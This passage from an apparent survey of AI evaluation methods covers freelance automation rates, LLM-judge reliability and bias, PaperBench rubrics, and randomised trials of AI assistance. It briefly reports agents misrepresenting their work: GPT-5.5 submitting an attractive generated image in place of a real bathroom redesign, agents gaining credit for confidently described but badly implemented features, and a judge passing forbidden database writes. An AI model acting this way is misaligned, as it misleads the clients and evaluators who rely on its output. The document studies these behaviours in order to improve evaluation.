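Most of the difference comes from the failures. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and the six agents in the main results averaged less than 2%. Many of them delivered corrupt files, or eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, which evaluators can reject with little judgement. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would agree 94.2% of the time.

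If the 94.4% is the average agreement between pairs of evaluators who either accept or reject, the published figures allow a rough estimate of kappa. When three evaluators split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so a disagreement rate of 5.6% means they split on about 8.4% of the work, more than four times as much as they accepted. Kappa is then between about 0.14 and 0.36, depending on whether the accepted work got two votes or three. For the comparisons between agents, Mazeika and colleagues put chance agreement at 33%, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. After correcting for chance, the comparisons were therefore at least as repeatable as the acceptance verdicts.

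Half credit makes a large difference here too. Only 5.9% of the comparisons between agents were direct contradictions, where one evaluator preferred the first agent and the other the second. If that figure also refers to pairs of evaluators, GDPval's formula would raise agreement on the same verdicts from 56.9% to about 75%.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex. Agents have since improved a lot. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an automation rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, dates the results to July 2026 and gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, a difference of less than one of the 240 projects. With that many projects, the 95% interval around 15.8% runs from about 12% to 21%.

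CAIS didn't publish a new agreement figure with these results, but agreement has probably fallen from 94.4%. If evaluators accept 15.8% of the work and their kappa is still between 0.14 and 0.36, they will agree only about 77% to 83% of the time. That drop by itself wouldn't mean they had become worse at evaluating. Checking whether they had would require CAIS to publish kappa, or at least the number of split votes, for each agent.

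Part of the rise in automation rates also comes from better conditions. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two. These conditions are closer to how companies use agents, which improves validity, but they make it harder to attribute the improvement to the models.

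CAIS also tried to replace its evaluators with an automated judge. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge accepted about as much of the earlier models' work as people had, then applied the judge to two newer models:

| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it accepted more than twice as much of the new models' work as they did. CAIS thinks the judge can't use professional software well enough to inspect the work properly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator. An evaluator has to open the 3D model, which is crude and untextured, to discover this. Another possible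 cause is the AI critic in the new setup. If agents revise their work until the critic approves it, an AI judge may rate the result more highly than a client would.

### GDPval without the experts

Experts take over an hour per comparison, so grading one model on all of GDPval takes them about 2,000 hours or more. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, therefore uses models as judges in GDPval-AA, its version of the 220 public tasks. At first Gemini 3 Pro did all the judging. For the current version, v2.1, the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. One of the three, chosen by sampling, judges each comparison, except that Gemini 3.8 Flash judges all those with audio or video.

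The matches are between two AI models, not between a model and a professional. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a match. The table comes from a version of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* that includes models released as late as November 2026:

| Model | Elo rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
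| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |

With a lead of 10 points, Claude Opus 5.5 should beat Kimi K3.1 Pro in about 51% of matches, so the leaderboard doesn't establish which of the three is best. As with METR's time horizons, the intervals don't account for how the results might shift if the scoring changed, for example if experts replaced the judges.

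There is little evidence that experts would choose the same winners. Artificial Analysis hides the models' names and randomises the order of the two submissions, which guards against some biases. The notes to an interview with its founders, *Artificial Analysis*, describe the first judge as extensively tested and free of self-preference, but give no figures. The most relevant numbers, OpenAI's 65.7% and 70.8%, come from a different grader, which compared AI work with human work and agreed less with experts when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. CAIS's experiment is encouraging about rankings, but it involved only a few models, and they were much further apart than the leaders are here.

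Claims about human level need more caution. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a secondary source, Artificial Analysis set the work of human experts at about 1000 points in June 2026, when Fable 5 led with 1818. Taken literally, that lead means Fable 5 would beat the experts 99% of the time. At about the same time, people were rejecting 84% of the model's freelance projects. The two results could both be accurate, because the freelance tasks include much more 3D work and video. But the 99% is calculated from the judges' verdicts using the Elo formula, and nobody asked experts to confirm it. The v2.1 scale is anchored to an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 points, so ratings no longer have a direct human reference point.

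### Clarifying, revising and working with others

Both benchmarks start after somebody has worked out what the client wants. GDPval puts the full context into the request, and Mazeika and colleagues went back to freelancers for missing details and materials. Real requests are often vaguer. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out things such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. A professional could have asked for the missing information, but GDPval-AA's instructions tell the agent that it can't interact with the user and should make reasonable assumptions.

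The client can't respond to a draft either. Some of the freelancers may have revised their work after a client's comments, in which case the agent's first submission is compared with a professional's second or third. The AI critic in CAIS's setup allows revision, but it has no information about what the client wants beyond the brief. Leaving out client feedback could lower the score of an agent that would respond well to it, or raise the score of one that would misunderstand it.

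GDPval leaves out tasks that require communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve a team or contact with the client, such as project management and tutoring. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole occupations. The customer-service tests described earlier include a conversation, but they can score it automatically only because each request has a known correct outcome. Adding a client to GDPval would require someone to play that client consistently, and experts would then have to compare pieces of work based on different answers from the client.

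## Long outputs graded against rubrics by model judges

GDPval's experts took over an hour to compare two pieces of work, but some work takes much longer to assess. For the OpenAI benchmark *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues had AI agents try to reproduce research papers. They found that grading one attempt can take an expert tens of hours. To make grading affordable, they divided each paper into small requirements and had a language model check them one at a time.

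### How PaperBench turns a paper into a percentage

The benchmark uses 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent receives the paper, some clarifications from its authors, internet access and a computer with one graphics processor. It may not look at the authors' code, and it doesn't see the rubric. It has to write its own code, including a script that runs all the experiments. The evaluators then run this script on a fresh machine, which makes it harder for an agent to pass off typed-in numbers as results.

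Each rubric is a tree. The requirement at the top is that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. Smaller requirements branch off below it and divide again, until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The requirements at the ends of the branches, called leaves, come in three types:

- Code leaves ask whether the agent's code correctly implements some part of the paper.
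- Execution leaves ask whether the script actually ran a particular experiment.
- Result leaves ask whether the output agrees with a particular finding.

The judge gives each leaf requirement a 1 or a 0. Every requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the agent's score for the paper.

Suppose a paper presents a new training method. An invented rubric for it has a code branch with weight 2 and an experiments branch with weight 1, each with two leaves:

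| Leaf | Branch | Weight in branch | Share of total | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code implements the new method | Code | 1 | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| Code searches for the best settings | Code | 1 | 33% | 1 | 0 |
| Script runs on all three datasets | Experiments | 1 | 8% | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy on the main dataset matches the paper | Experiments | 3 | 25% | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 1 for code and 1/4 for experiments. Code has twice the weight of experiments, so agent A's total is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.25) / 3, or 75%. Agent B scores 1/2 for code and 3/4 for experiments, which gives 58%. Agent A ranks higher, although only agent B obtained the paper's main result. If experiments had twice the weight of code instead, agent A would drop to 50% and agent B would rise to 67%.

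Both weightings are defensible, because some readers want to know whether agents can write research code, which the original weighting suits, and others want to know whether agents can get the results, which the swapped one suits. In PaperBench, two research engineers drafted each rubric and revised it with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. They set the weights by importance, not difficulty, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics would have been no less valid. An evaluator can test how much the choice of weights matters by recalculating the scores with other reasonable weights and checking whether the ranking changes.

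### A score of 24% with no results

Starace and colleagues tested six models. With the basic scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 21.0% and o1 second with 13.2%. Many models stopped early, so they also tried a scaffold that kept models working until time ran out. With it, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%, reversing their order.

The scores by leaf type show where the points came from. The last row gives the best of three attempts by people who had or were studying for a machine-learning PhD, and it covers only three of the papers.

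| | Code | Execution | Results | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic scaffold | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1, longer-working scaffold | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| People, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% | 41.4% |

The o1 agent matched none of the results and still scored 24.4%, almost entirely for code that the judge thought was right. For the score to be that high, code leaves must carry roughly half the weight or more. Only 566 of the 8,316 leaves concern results. Starace and colleagues wanted to give partial credit so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved, and the rubrics do that well. But a score of 24% doesn't mean the agent can reproduce a quarter of a paper's findings.

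The agent's overall score is also less precise than the published standard error of 0.7 points suggests, because that figure covers only repeated runs on the same 20 papers. The agent's average score on a single paper ranged from about 10% to 47%, which gives an estimated standard error of about 2.4 points for a new sample of 20 similar papers. Starace and colleagues argue that the number of papers understates the size of the benchmark because each paper's rubric has so many leaves, but the leaves for one paper aren't independent. An agent that never gets the central method to work will fail dozens of them for that reason alone.

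The models in the table are long out of date, and later scores are not always comparable with theirs. A cheaper version of the benchmark grades only the code leaves and doesn't run the script. Starace and colleagues found that o1's scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a subset of the cheaper version and limited some agents to one hour, so a higher score there wouldn't show that agents had improved at the full task.

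### Checking the judge leaf by leaf

To test the judge, Starace and colleagues collected partial replications of five papers and had experts grade every leaf. The judge they chose, based on o3-mini, gave the same grade as the expert on 83% of leaves, compared with 48% for random guessing. It cost about $66 per submission, while they estimated that a human grader would cost about $1,200.

The judge's F1 score, which falls below its maximum of 1 when the judge passes bad work or fails good work, was 0.94 on result leaves, 0.82 on execution leaves and 0.72 on code leaves. The score was lowest on code leaves, which carry the most weight, and highest on result leaves, which agents almost never passed.

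A single figure like F1 also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh. Suppose an agent meets 20% of its requirements, all equally weighted. Wrongly passing one in ten of the unmet requirements adds 8 percentage points to the score, while wrongly failing one in ten of the met ones subtracts only 2. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting both error rates for each checklist item. It also warns against treating a reliability coefficient as a property of the judge, since the coefficient depends partly on the answers graded.

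Starace and colleagues treated the experts' grades as correct, so the 83% doesn't show how often a second expert would have agreed with the first. The figure also may not apply to agents' replications. People or programs had made the graded replications from scratch or by altering the original authors' code, and agents may make different mistakes. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge had a similar problem, since it matched people's acceptance rate on older agents but not on newer ones.

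### Why narrow questions are easier to agree on

Two graders are less likely to disagree about whether code divides rewards into 32 bins than about whether a replication is good. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of questions about software projects, had three experts and three model judges rate the same answers on several criteria. Krippendorff's alpha for correctness was 0.84 among the experts and 0.91 among the models. For clarity, it was 0.32 among the experts and 0.41 among the models.

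The same pattern appears in medicine. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians write separate criteria for each medical conversation, and a model judge checks the AI's answers against them. A small study of simulated consultations, *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), compared such checklists with broader ratings. When pairs of people rated the naturalness, fluency and coherence of 12 dialogues, they agreed hardly better than chance. On the clinical checklist, a model judge agreed moderately with people over 67 dialogues, with an intraclass correlation (roughly the share of variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the pieces of work) of 0.41. The correlation was 0.85 for exam stations with only a patient and no documents. These results are preliminary, and the checklist figures measure agreement between a model and people, while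 the figures for the broader ratings measure agreement between people.

Narrow criteria can miss problems that the rubric doesn't list, however. PaperBench's graders can stop at the leaves only because each rubric rests on the assumption that meeting all the smaller requirements amounts to meeting the larger one, which holds if the list is complete. An agent might implement every part of a method correctly but accidentally train on the test data. Each code leaf could pass, and the agent would fail only if the rubric listed the leak or the leak spoiled a result that the rubric checks. The judge might miss the leak too, because it grades one requirement at a time and, if a submission is large, reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant.

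Mazeika and colleagues gave up on rubrics for freelance work for this reason. Checking the whole output is harder for model judges too. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with three human annotators on 200 cases from coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with people on local questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They did worse on whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking everything it did over a long log.

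An evaluator could ask for an overall grade alongside the leaves. Graders would agree less on that grade, but a submission with a high rubric score and a low overall grade would deserve a closer look. Starace and colleagues tried an intermediate approach, in which the judge graded whole branches instead of leaves. On one submission this gave nearly the same score at a tenth of the cost, but in some other cases it worked badly.

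### Agreeing with itself, with other judges and with people

A judge can repeat its verdicts consistently and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges from nine providers on three sets of paired answers. For 16 of the judges, it measured both agreement across repeated runs and position bias, the tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first or second. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability, 0.992, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat reliability of 0.988 but favored one position about 62% of the time. The customer-service judge that passed nearly all forbidden database writes also repeated its verdicts almost perfectly.

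Norman and colleagues set the judges' temperature to 0, which reduces random variation, so judges in ordinary use may be less repeatable. Repeating each judgement and taking the majority verdict helps, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which ran each question 50 times, found little gain beyond about 20 repeats. It also found that forcing a judge to choose between two answers exaggerates differences that may not exist. If two replications are equally good and the judge slightly prefers one author's style, a majority vote over 20 runs will turn that preference into a clear win.

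Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agreement between different judges in *TraderBench* by giving three judges the same set of answers by GPT-5.2. In the last of the benchmark's four sections, scores come from the results of simulated cryptocurrency trades rather than from a judge.

| Judge | Finding financial facts | Financial reasoning | Options trading | Crypto trading | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
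| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.2 | 81.7 | 58.8 | 47.1 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.6 | 87.3 | 62.1 | 47.4 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.4 | 68.3 | 55.7 | 47.4 | 55.2 |

Three model judges graded identical answers, but their scores for finding financial facts differ by up to 28.8 points. That section has only 18 tasks, so the gap equals full marks on about five of them. Gemini 3 Flash accounts for nearly all of the gap, because the other two judges are only 1.2 points apart. GPT-5.2 gave higher marks than Gemini 3 Flash for reasoning and options trading, so Gemini 3 Flash isn't consistently the most lenient judge.

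The crypto scores were highly repeatable, which is a good argument for measuring an outcome where one exists. But they didn't distinguish between seven of the 12 models in the benchmark. Those seven scored between 32 and 34 in every market condition, probably because they traded very little or just held what they had bought.

Yuan and colleagues compared the judges on one agent's answers, so they couldn't check whether the ranking of agents would change too. Other studies suggest rankings are more stable than scores. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judges marked models on magistrate-level legal tasks, and their rankings of the models had a concordance of 0.984, where 1 means identical rankings. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges gave different scores but ranked the tested settings in the same order.

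These studies ranked averages over many answers, but judges agree less about individual pieces of work. According to *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Chou (2026) found intraclass correlations of only 0.457 to 0.565 among judges of code quality and concluded that the judges aren't interchangeable. The attitude the prompt told them to take also had a large effect. Individual people can be just as inconsistent. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports intraclass correlations of 0.49 to 0.55 for single human ratings of interpretive answers. Averaging several ratings raised the reliability to an acceptable level.

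This makes it hard to check a judge against one qualified person. In *DeepRepoQA*, GPT-5.4's ratings correlated at 0.87 with the first expert's, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's at 0.66. With the other two experts, Claude correlated at about 0.92 and GPT-5.4 at 0.79. An evaluator who had hired only one expert would have chosen a different judge depending on which expert it was.

What the people were asked also matters, because a judge that predicts which answer people like may be poor at finding mistakes. In Norman and colleagues' study of 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa at matching people's preferences between chat answers. On a set of answers labelled for objective correctness, it ranked 20th, with a kappa of 0.28, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.88.

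Norman and colleagues also report that the judges agreed with people's preferences about 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which explains only part of it. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw agreement figure excludes comparisons that people called a tie. If kappa includes them, as seems likely, much of the gap comes from how the judges handled ties.

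Even high agreement with human labels is weak evidence of a judge's validity if the judge can achieve it without assessing the quality being graded. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that scoring methods that did not measure the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. A more direct test is to change an answer in a way that should alter the verdict, such as reversing the sign of a result, and check whether the verdict changes.

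### Position, length and self-preference

A judge that checks rubric leaves one at a time avoids this form of position bias because it doesn't compare answers. When a judge does compare answers, showing them in both orders, as Anand did, helps more reliably than using a better model. In Norman and colleagues' study, the bias was close to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, still gave one position 58% of the wins. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges of increasing size from the same model family. Only moving from the smallest judge to the next size up gave a clear improvement, and stronger judges reduced position and length bias without removing either.

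Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. Earlier studies found much larger effects, so newer judges may be less biased toward length. But the correlation doesn't control for quality. If the longer answers were slightly worse on average, a preference for length could cancel out a preference for quality and leave a correlation near zero. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt for comparisons and warn that the result may not hold for other rubrics.

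Features other than length can also make an answer look better than it is. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 judges of code and found that renaming variables or adding misleading comments changed verdicts from all of them. This is a risk for PaperBench because its judge reads the agent's own documentation along with the code, so an agent could get credit for a feature it describes confidently but implements badly. Starace and colleagues suggest testing judges with submissions designed to fool them.

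Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to measure. Measuring it requires answers from several models, each graded by several judges, and an independent measure of quality. Without that independent measure, a judge that rates its own answers highly may simply be right that they are better. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and two other judges grade GPT-5.2's answers. GPT-5.2 gave higher marks than the other two judges for reasoning and options trading, but not overall. Because the judges graded no other model's answers, the higher marks could reflect either self-preference or leniency in those sections. Norman and colleagues didn't measure self-preference.

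### Panels of judges and the mistakes they share

If judges differ, an evaluator can average the grades of several. Suppose each judge misgrades 20% of the leaves and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three judges is then wrong on about 10% of leaves, and a majority of nine on about 2%. Now suppose half of each judge's mistakes are on the same leaves, because something about those leaves fools every judge. A majority of three is then wrong on about 13% and a majority of nine on about 10%, and adding more judges cannot bring the error below 10%. The judges would also be unanimous on the leaves that fool them all, so their agreement would not show that a grade is correct.

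There is little evidence that combining judges from different companies makes their mistakes more independent. In *Magis-Bench*, two of the four judges came from Google, and they agreed slightly less with each other than one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the three model judges agreed much more with one another than the three human annotators did. The paper interprets this as a pattern that the models share and people don't. That could be right, but the human agreement figure is hard to interpret because nearly all the ratings were close to the top of the scale, which tends to lower chance-corrected coefficients.

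Panels can still be useful. *SE-Jury* (2025) combined five ways of judging code, selecting a suitable subset for each task, and its scores correlated better with human judgement than other automatic methods' scores did. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), a panel was a safe choice when nobody knew which judge was best for the task, but the best single judge did better than the panel. Finding that judge requires a sample of work graded by qualified people. The same sample can reveal shared mistakes if it includes rubric items on which all the judges agreed. Evaluators often ask people to grade only the cases where judges disagree, which saves money but leaves the unanimous mistakes in the score.

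## Randomised trials with people using AI

Most of the evaluations described so far score work that an AI system did by itself. But many people use AI to help with work that they still do and are responsible for, and their employers want to know whether it makes them faster or improves their work. The model's score alone can't show this, because the result also depends on what people ask the model and what they do with its answers. A randomised trial measures the effect directly by choosing at random who may use AI, or for which tasks.

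Suppose the invoice firm keeps its accountants and considers buying them an AI assistant. If it compared the accountants who already use one with those who don't, the users might be faster simply because they are better with computers. So the firm tosses a coin for each month-end job to decide whether the accountant may use the assistant. Accountants who may use it can word their requests as they like, or ignore it altogether. The firm has to standardise only the assignment and the outcome, such as the hours until the ledger balances, because random assignment balances differences in skill, habit and difficulty across the two sets of jobs on average. Any remaining imbalance is random error, which shrinks as the number of jobs grows.

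Recorded hours leave less room for opinion than a judge's mark, but accountants who record their own hours know which jobs they did with AI, and this could affect what they record. The trial's confidence interval shows the reliability of its estimate, meaning how much the estimate might change with another sample of jobs and people.

### Nineteen per cent slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI use that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The tasks were bug fixes, new features and other work the developers wanted to do anyway, and took two hours on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

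Developers first described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They worked on each task until they were satisfied, usually took the work through the project's normal review, and reported the hours they had spent.

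Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the coin had happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression that has roughly this form:

log(hours) = *a* + *b* × (1 if AI is allowed, 0 if not) + *c* × log(forecast hours without AI)

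The effect of AI on completion time is e^*b* − 1, so a *b* of about 0.17 means tasks take 19% longer with AI. The forecasts also make the estimate more precise. They correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, and if the logarithms have the same correlation, the forecasts explain 36% of the variance in log time. This narrows the interval by a fifth. Matching that precision without the forecasts would take about 56% more tasks.

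The developers forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%, although the trial found that it had slowed them down. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. METR (2026) later surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The value of work isn't the same as speed, so these estimates don't contradict the trial. But METR doubts that the gains were this large, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

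Some objective outcomes would also have been misleading. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain. But longer code can do the same job as shorter code, and developers can split one change into several. Becker and colleagues avoided both problems by defining the tasks before random assignment and measuring the time to finish them.

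The 19% is the effect of allowing developers to use AI. In the screen recordings that METR labelled, developers did not use AI on about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. The effect of allowing AI is the right measure for an employer deciding whether to allow it, but measuring the effect of using AI on every task would require a different trial.

It is less clear how far the result extends to other programmers. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size (1.1 million lines of code on average) contributed to the slowdown. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI made them about 21% faster, with a wide confidence interval. Giving everyone one task removes differences in task difficulty from the comparison but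 makes the result depend on that task. Both trials could be right about their own settings, but they also differed in their tools, participants and dates, so nobody can attribute the opposite results to any single difference.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected more than 800 tasks from 143 projects (METR, 2026). The new participants came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones.

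| Trial and group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speed-up, although both intervals are also consistent with no effect. If the samples in the first two rows were independent, their estimates would differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of a change. But six of the original developers didn't return, and those who did may have differed from them.

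Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the second trial gave an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusal more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

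Random assignment can't correct for this selection, because it happens after developers have chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 tasks would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, 80 of them take 9.5 hours and the other 20 take 2 hours, so AI saves 20% of the total time. If developers hold back half of the 20 tasks where AI helps most, a perfectly run trial finds a saving of 13%. If they hold back all 20, it finds 5%. Each figure is correct for the tasks in the trial. Running the trial on ten times as many tasks would narrow the confidence interval around 13% but would not move the estimate closer to 20%.

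The trial therefore measured the average effect of AI on tasks that developers were willing to do without it, among developers willing to work that way. This average can fall even as AI improves, because the tasks where AI becomes most useful drop out of the sample. An employer who already lets everyone use AI would be more interested in those missing tasks.

Other problems arose after randomisation and were worse because they affected the comparison between working with and without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it was. Some also found it hard to report their hours when they did unrelated work while an agent was running. Counting all the waiting time would overstate how long they spent working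 with AI, whereas leaving it all out would omit any time they spent attending to the agent.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true speed-up. This is plausible, but developers hold back tasks on which they expect AI to help a lot, and in the first trial their expectations were wrong on average even about the direction of the effect. If they can still tell which tasks suit AI better than others, leaving those tasks out does lower the estimated speed-up. Differences in quality could instead make the estimates overstate the benefit, since some developers said that the finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, and finishing faster is less useful if the result is worse.

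Every alternative METR proposes has drawbacks. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to give up AI for a while. Assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none would give them less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more developers would refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. METR also plans to use surveys, observational data and tests of agents working alone. It could also go back to giving everyone the same task, as Google did.

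METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody has to work without AI in this design, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. However, the design measures the advantage of one model over another and can't show how much either adds to unaided work. The pilot also used a single task. As Shavelson and colleagues found with schoolchildren, results on one practical task can be a poor guide to results on the next, and adding participants doesn't reduce that error.

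### Medical advice for real and simulated patients

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested people who, unlike the developers, mostly lacked the expertise to check what the AI produced. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, which asked them to imagine having symptoms and decide what to do. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that informed their choice.

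Bean and colleagues assigned participants at random to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the relevant conditions. When participants named conditions, their answer counted as correct if it included at least one from the list.

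The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% in each group | below 44.2% in each group |
| Controls | more often than people using the models | no significant difference from people using the models |

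The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher for controls than for people using the models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), even though the models could nearly always name a relevant condition themselves. The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people, because it didn't penalise wrong guesses. Longer lists therefore had more chances to match, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. This could explain why the controls did better than people using the models only if the controls wrote longer lists.

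The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, far less often than when they were given the whole scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out necessary details, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

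People were also only slightly better than chance at picking out the models' relevant suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that people then put in their answers, 39% were relevant.

Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, predicted these results. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it got fewer than 20% of the matching scenarios right. The simulated patients captured some of the loss, since they named relevant conditions much less often than the models did alone. But they did as well as the models alone at choosing the type of care, while real people did worse.

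The simulation was also far more repeatable than real conversations. Each model was run ten times on each scenario, and in 26 of the 30 combinations the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never. But when a scenario's simulated score was 10 percentage points higher, its score with real people was only about 2 to 3 points higher, and simulated and real scores for naming conditions showed no visible relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. The slopes relating real scores to simulated ones would also be shallow even if the simulator ranked the scenarios correctly, because its scores were nearly all 0% or 100% while people's fell in between. The evidence that the simulation overstated people's success is therefore stronger than the evidence that it couldn't tell easy scenarios from hard ones.

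As with the simulated customers described earlier, the remedy is to include some real users, at least to check the simulator. Bean and colleagues still didn't test patients. They paid participants £2.25 to read about symptoms they didn't have, and fear or pain might change how people describe their own. But dropout was much less of a problem than in METR's second trial. Between 20 and 30 people in each group quit after starting a conversation or joining the control group, which gives no sign that the group they were assigned to made them quit.

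### Nine successes among 153 people

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured whether novices could complete practical procedures in a laboratory, a more realistic outcome than a written answer. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models, over 39 four-hour sessions. They registered the main outcome, completion of a core sequence of three tasks, before the participants started. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

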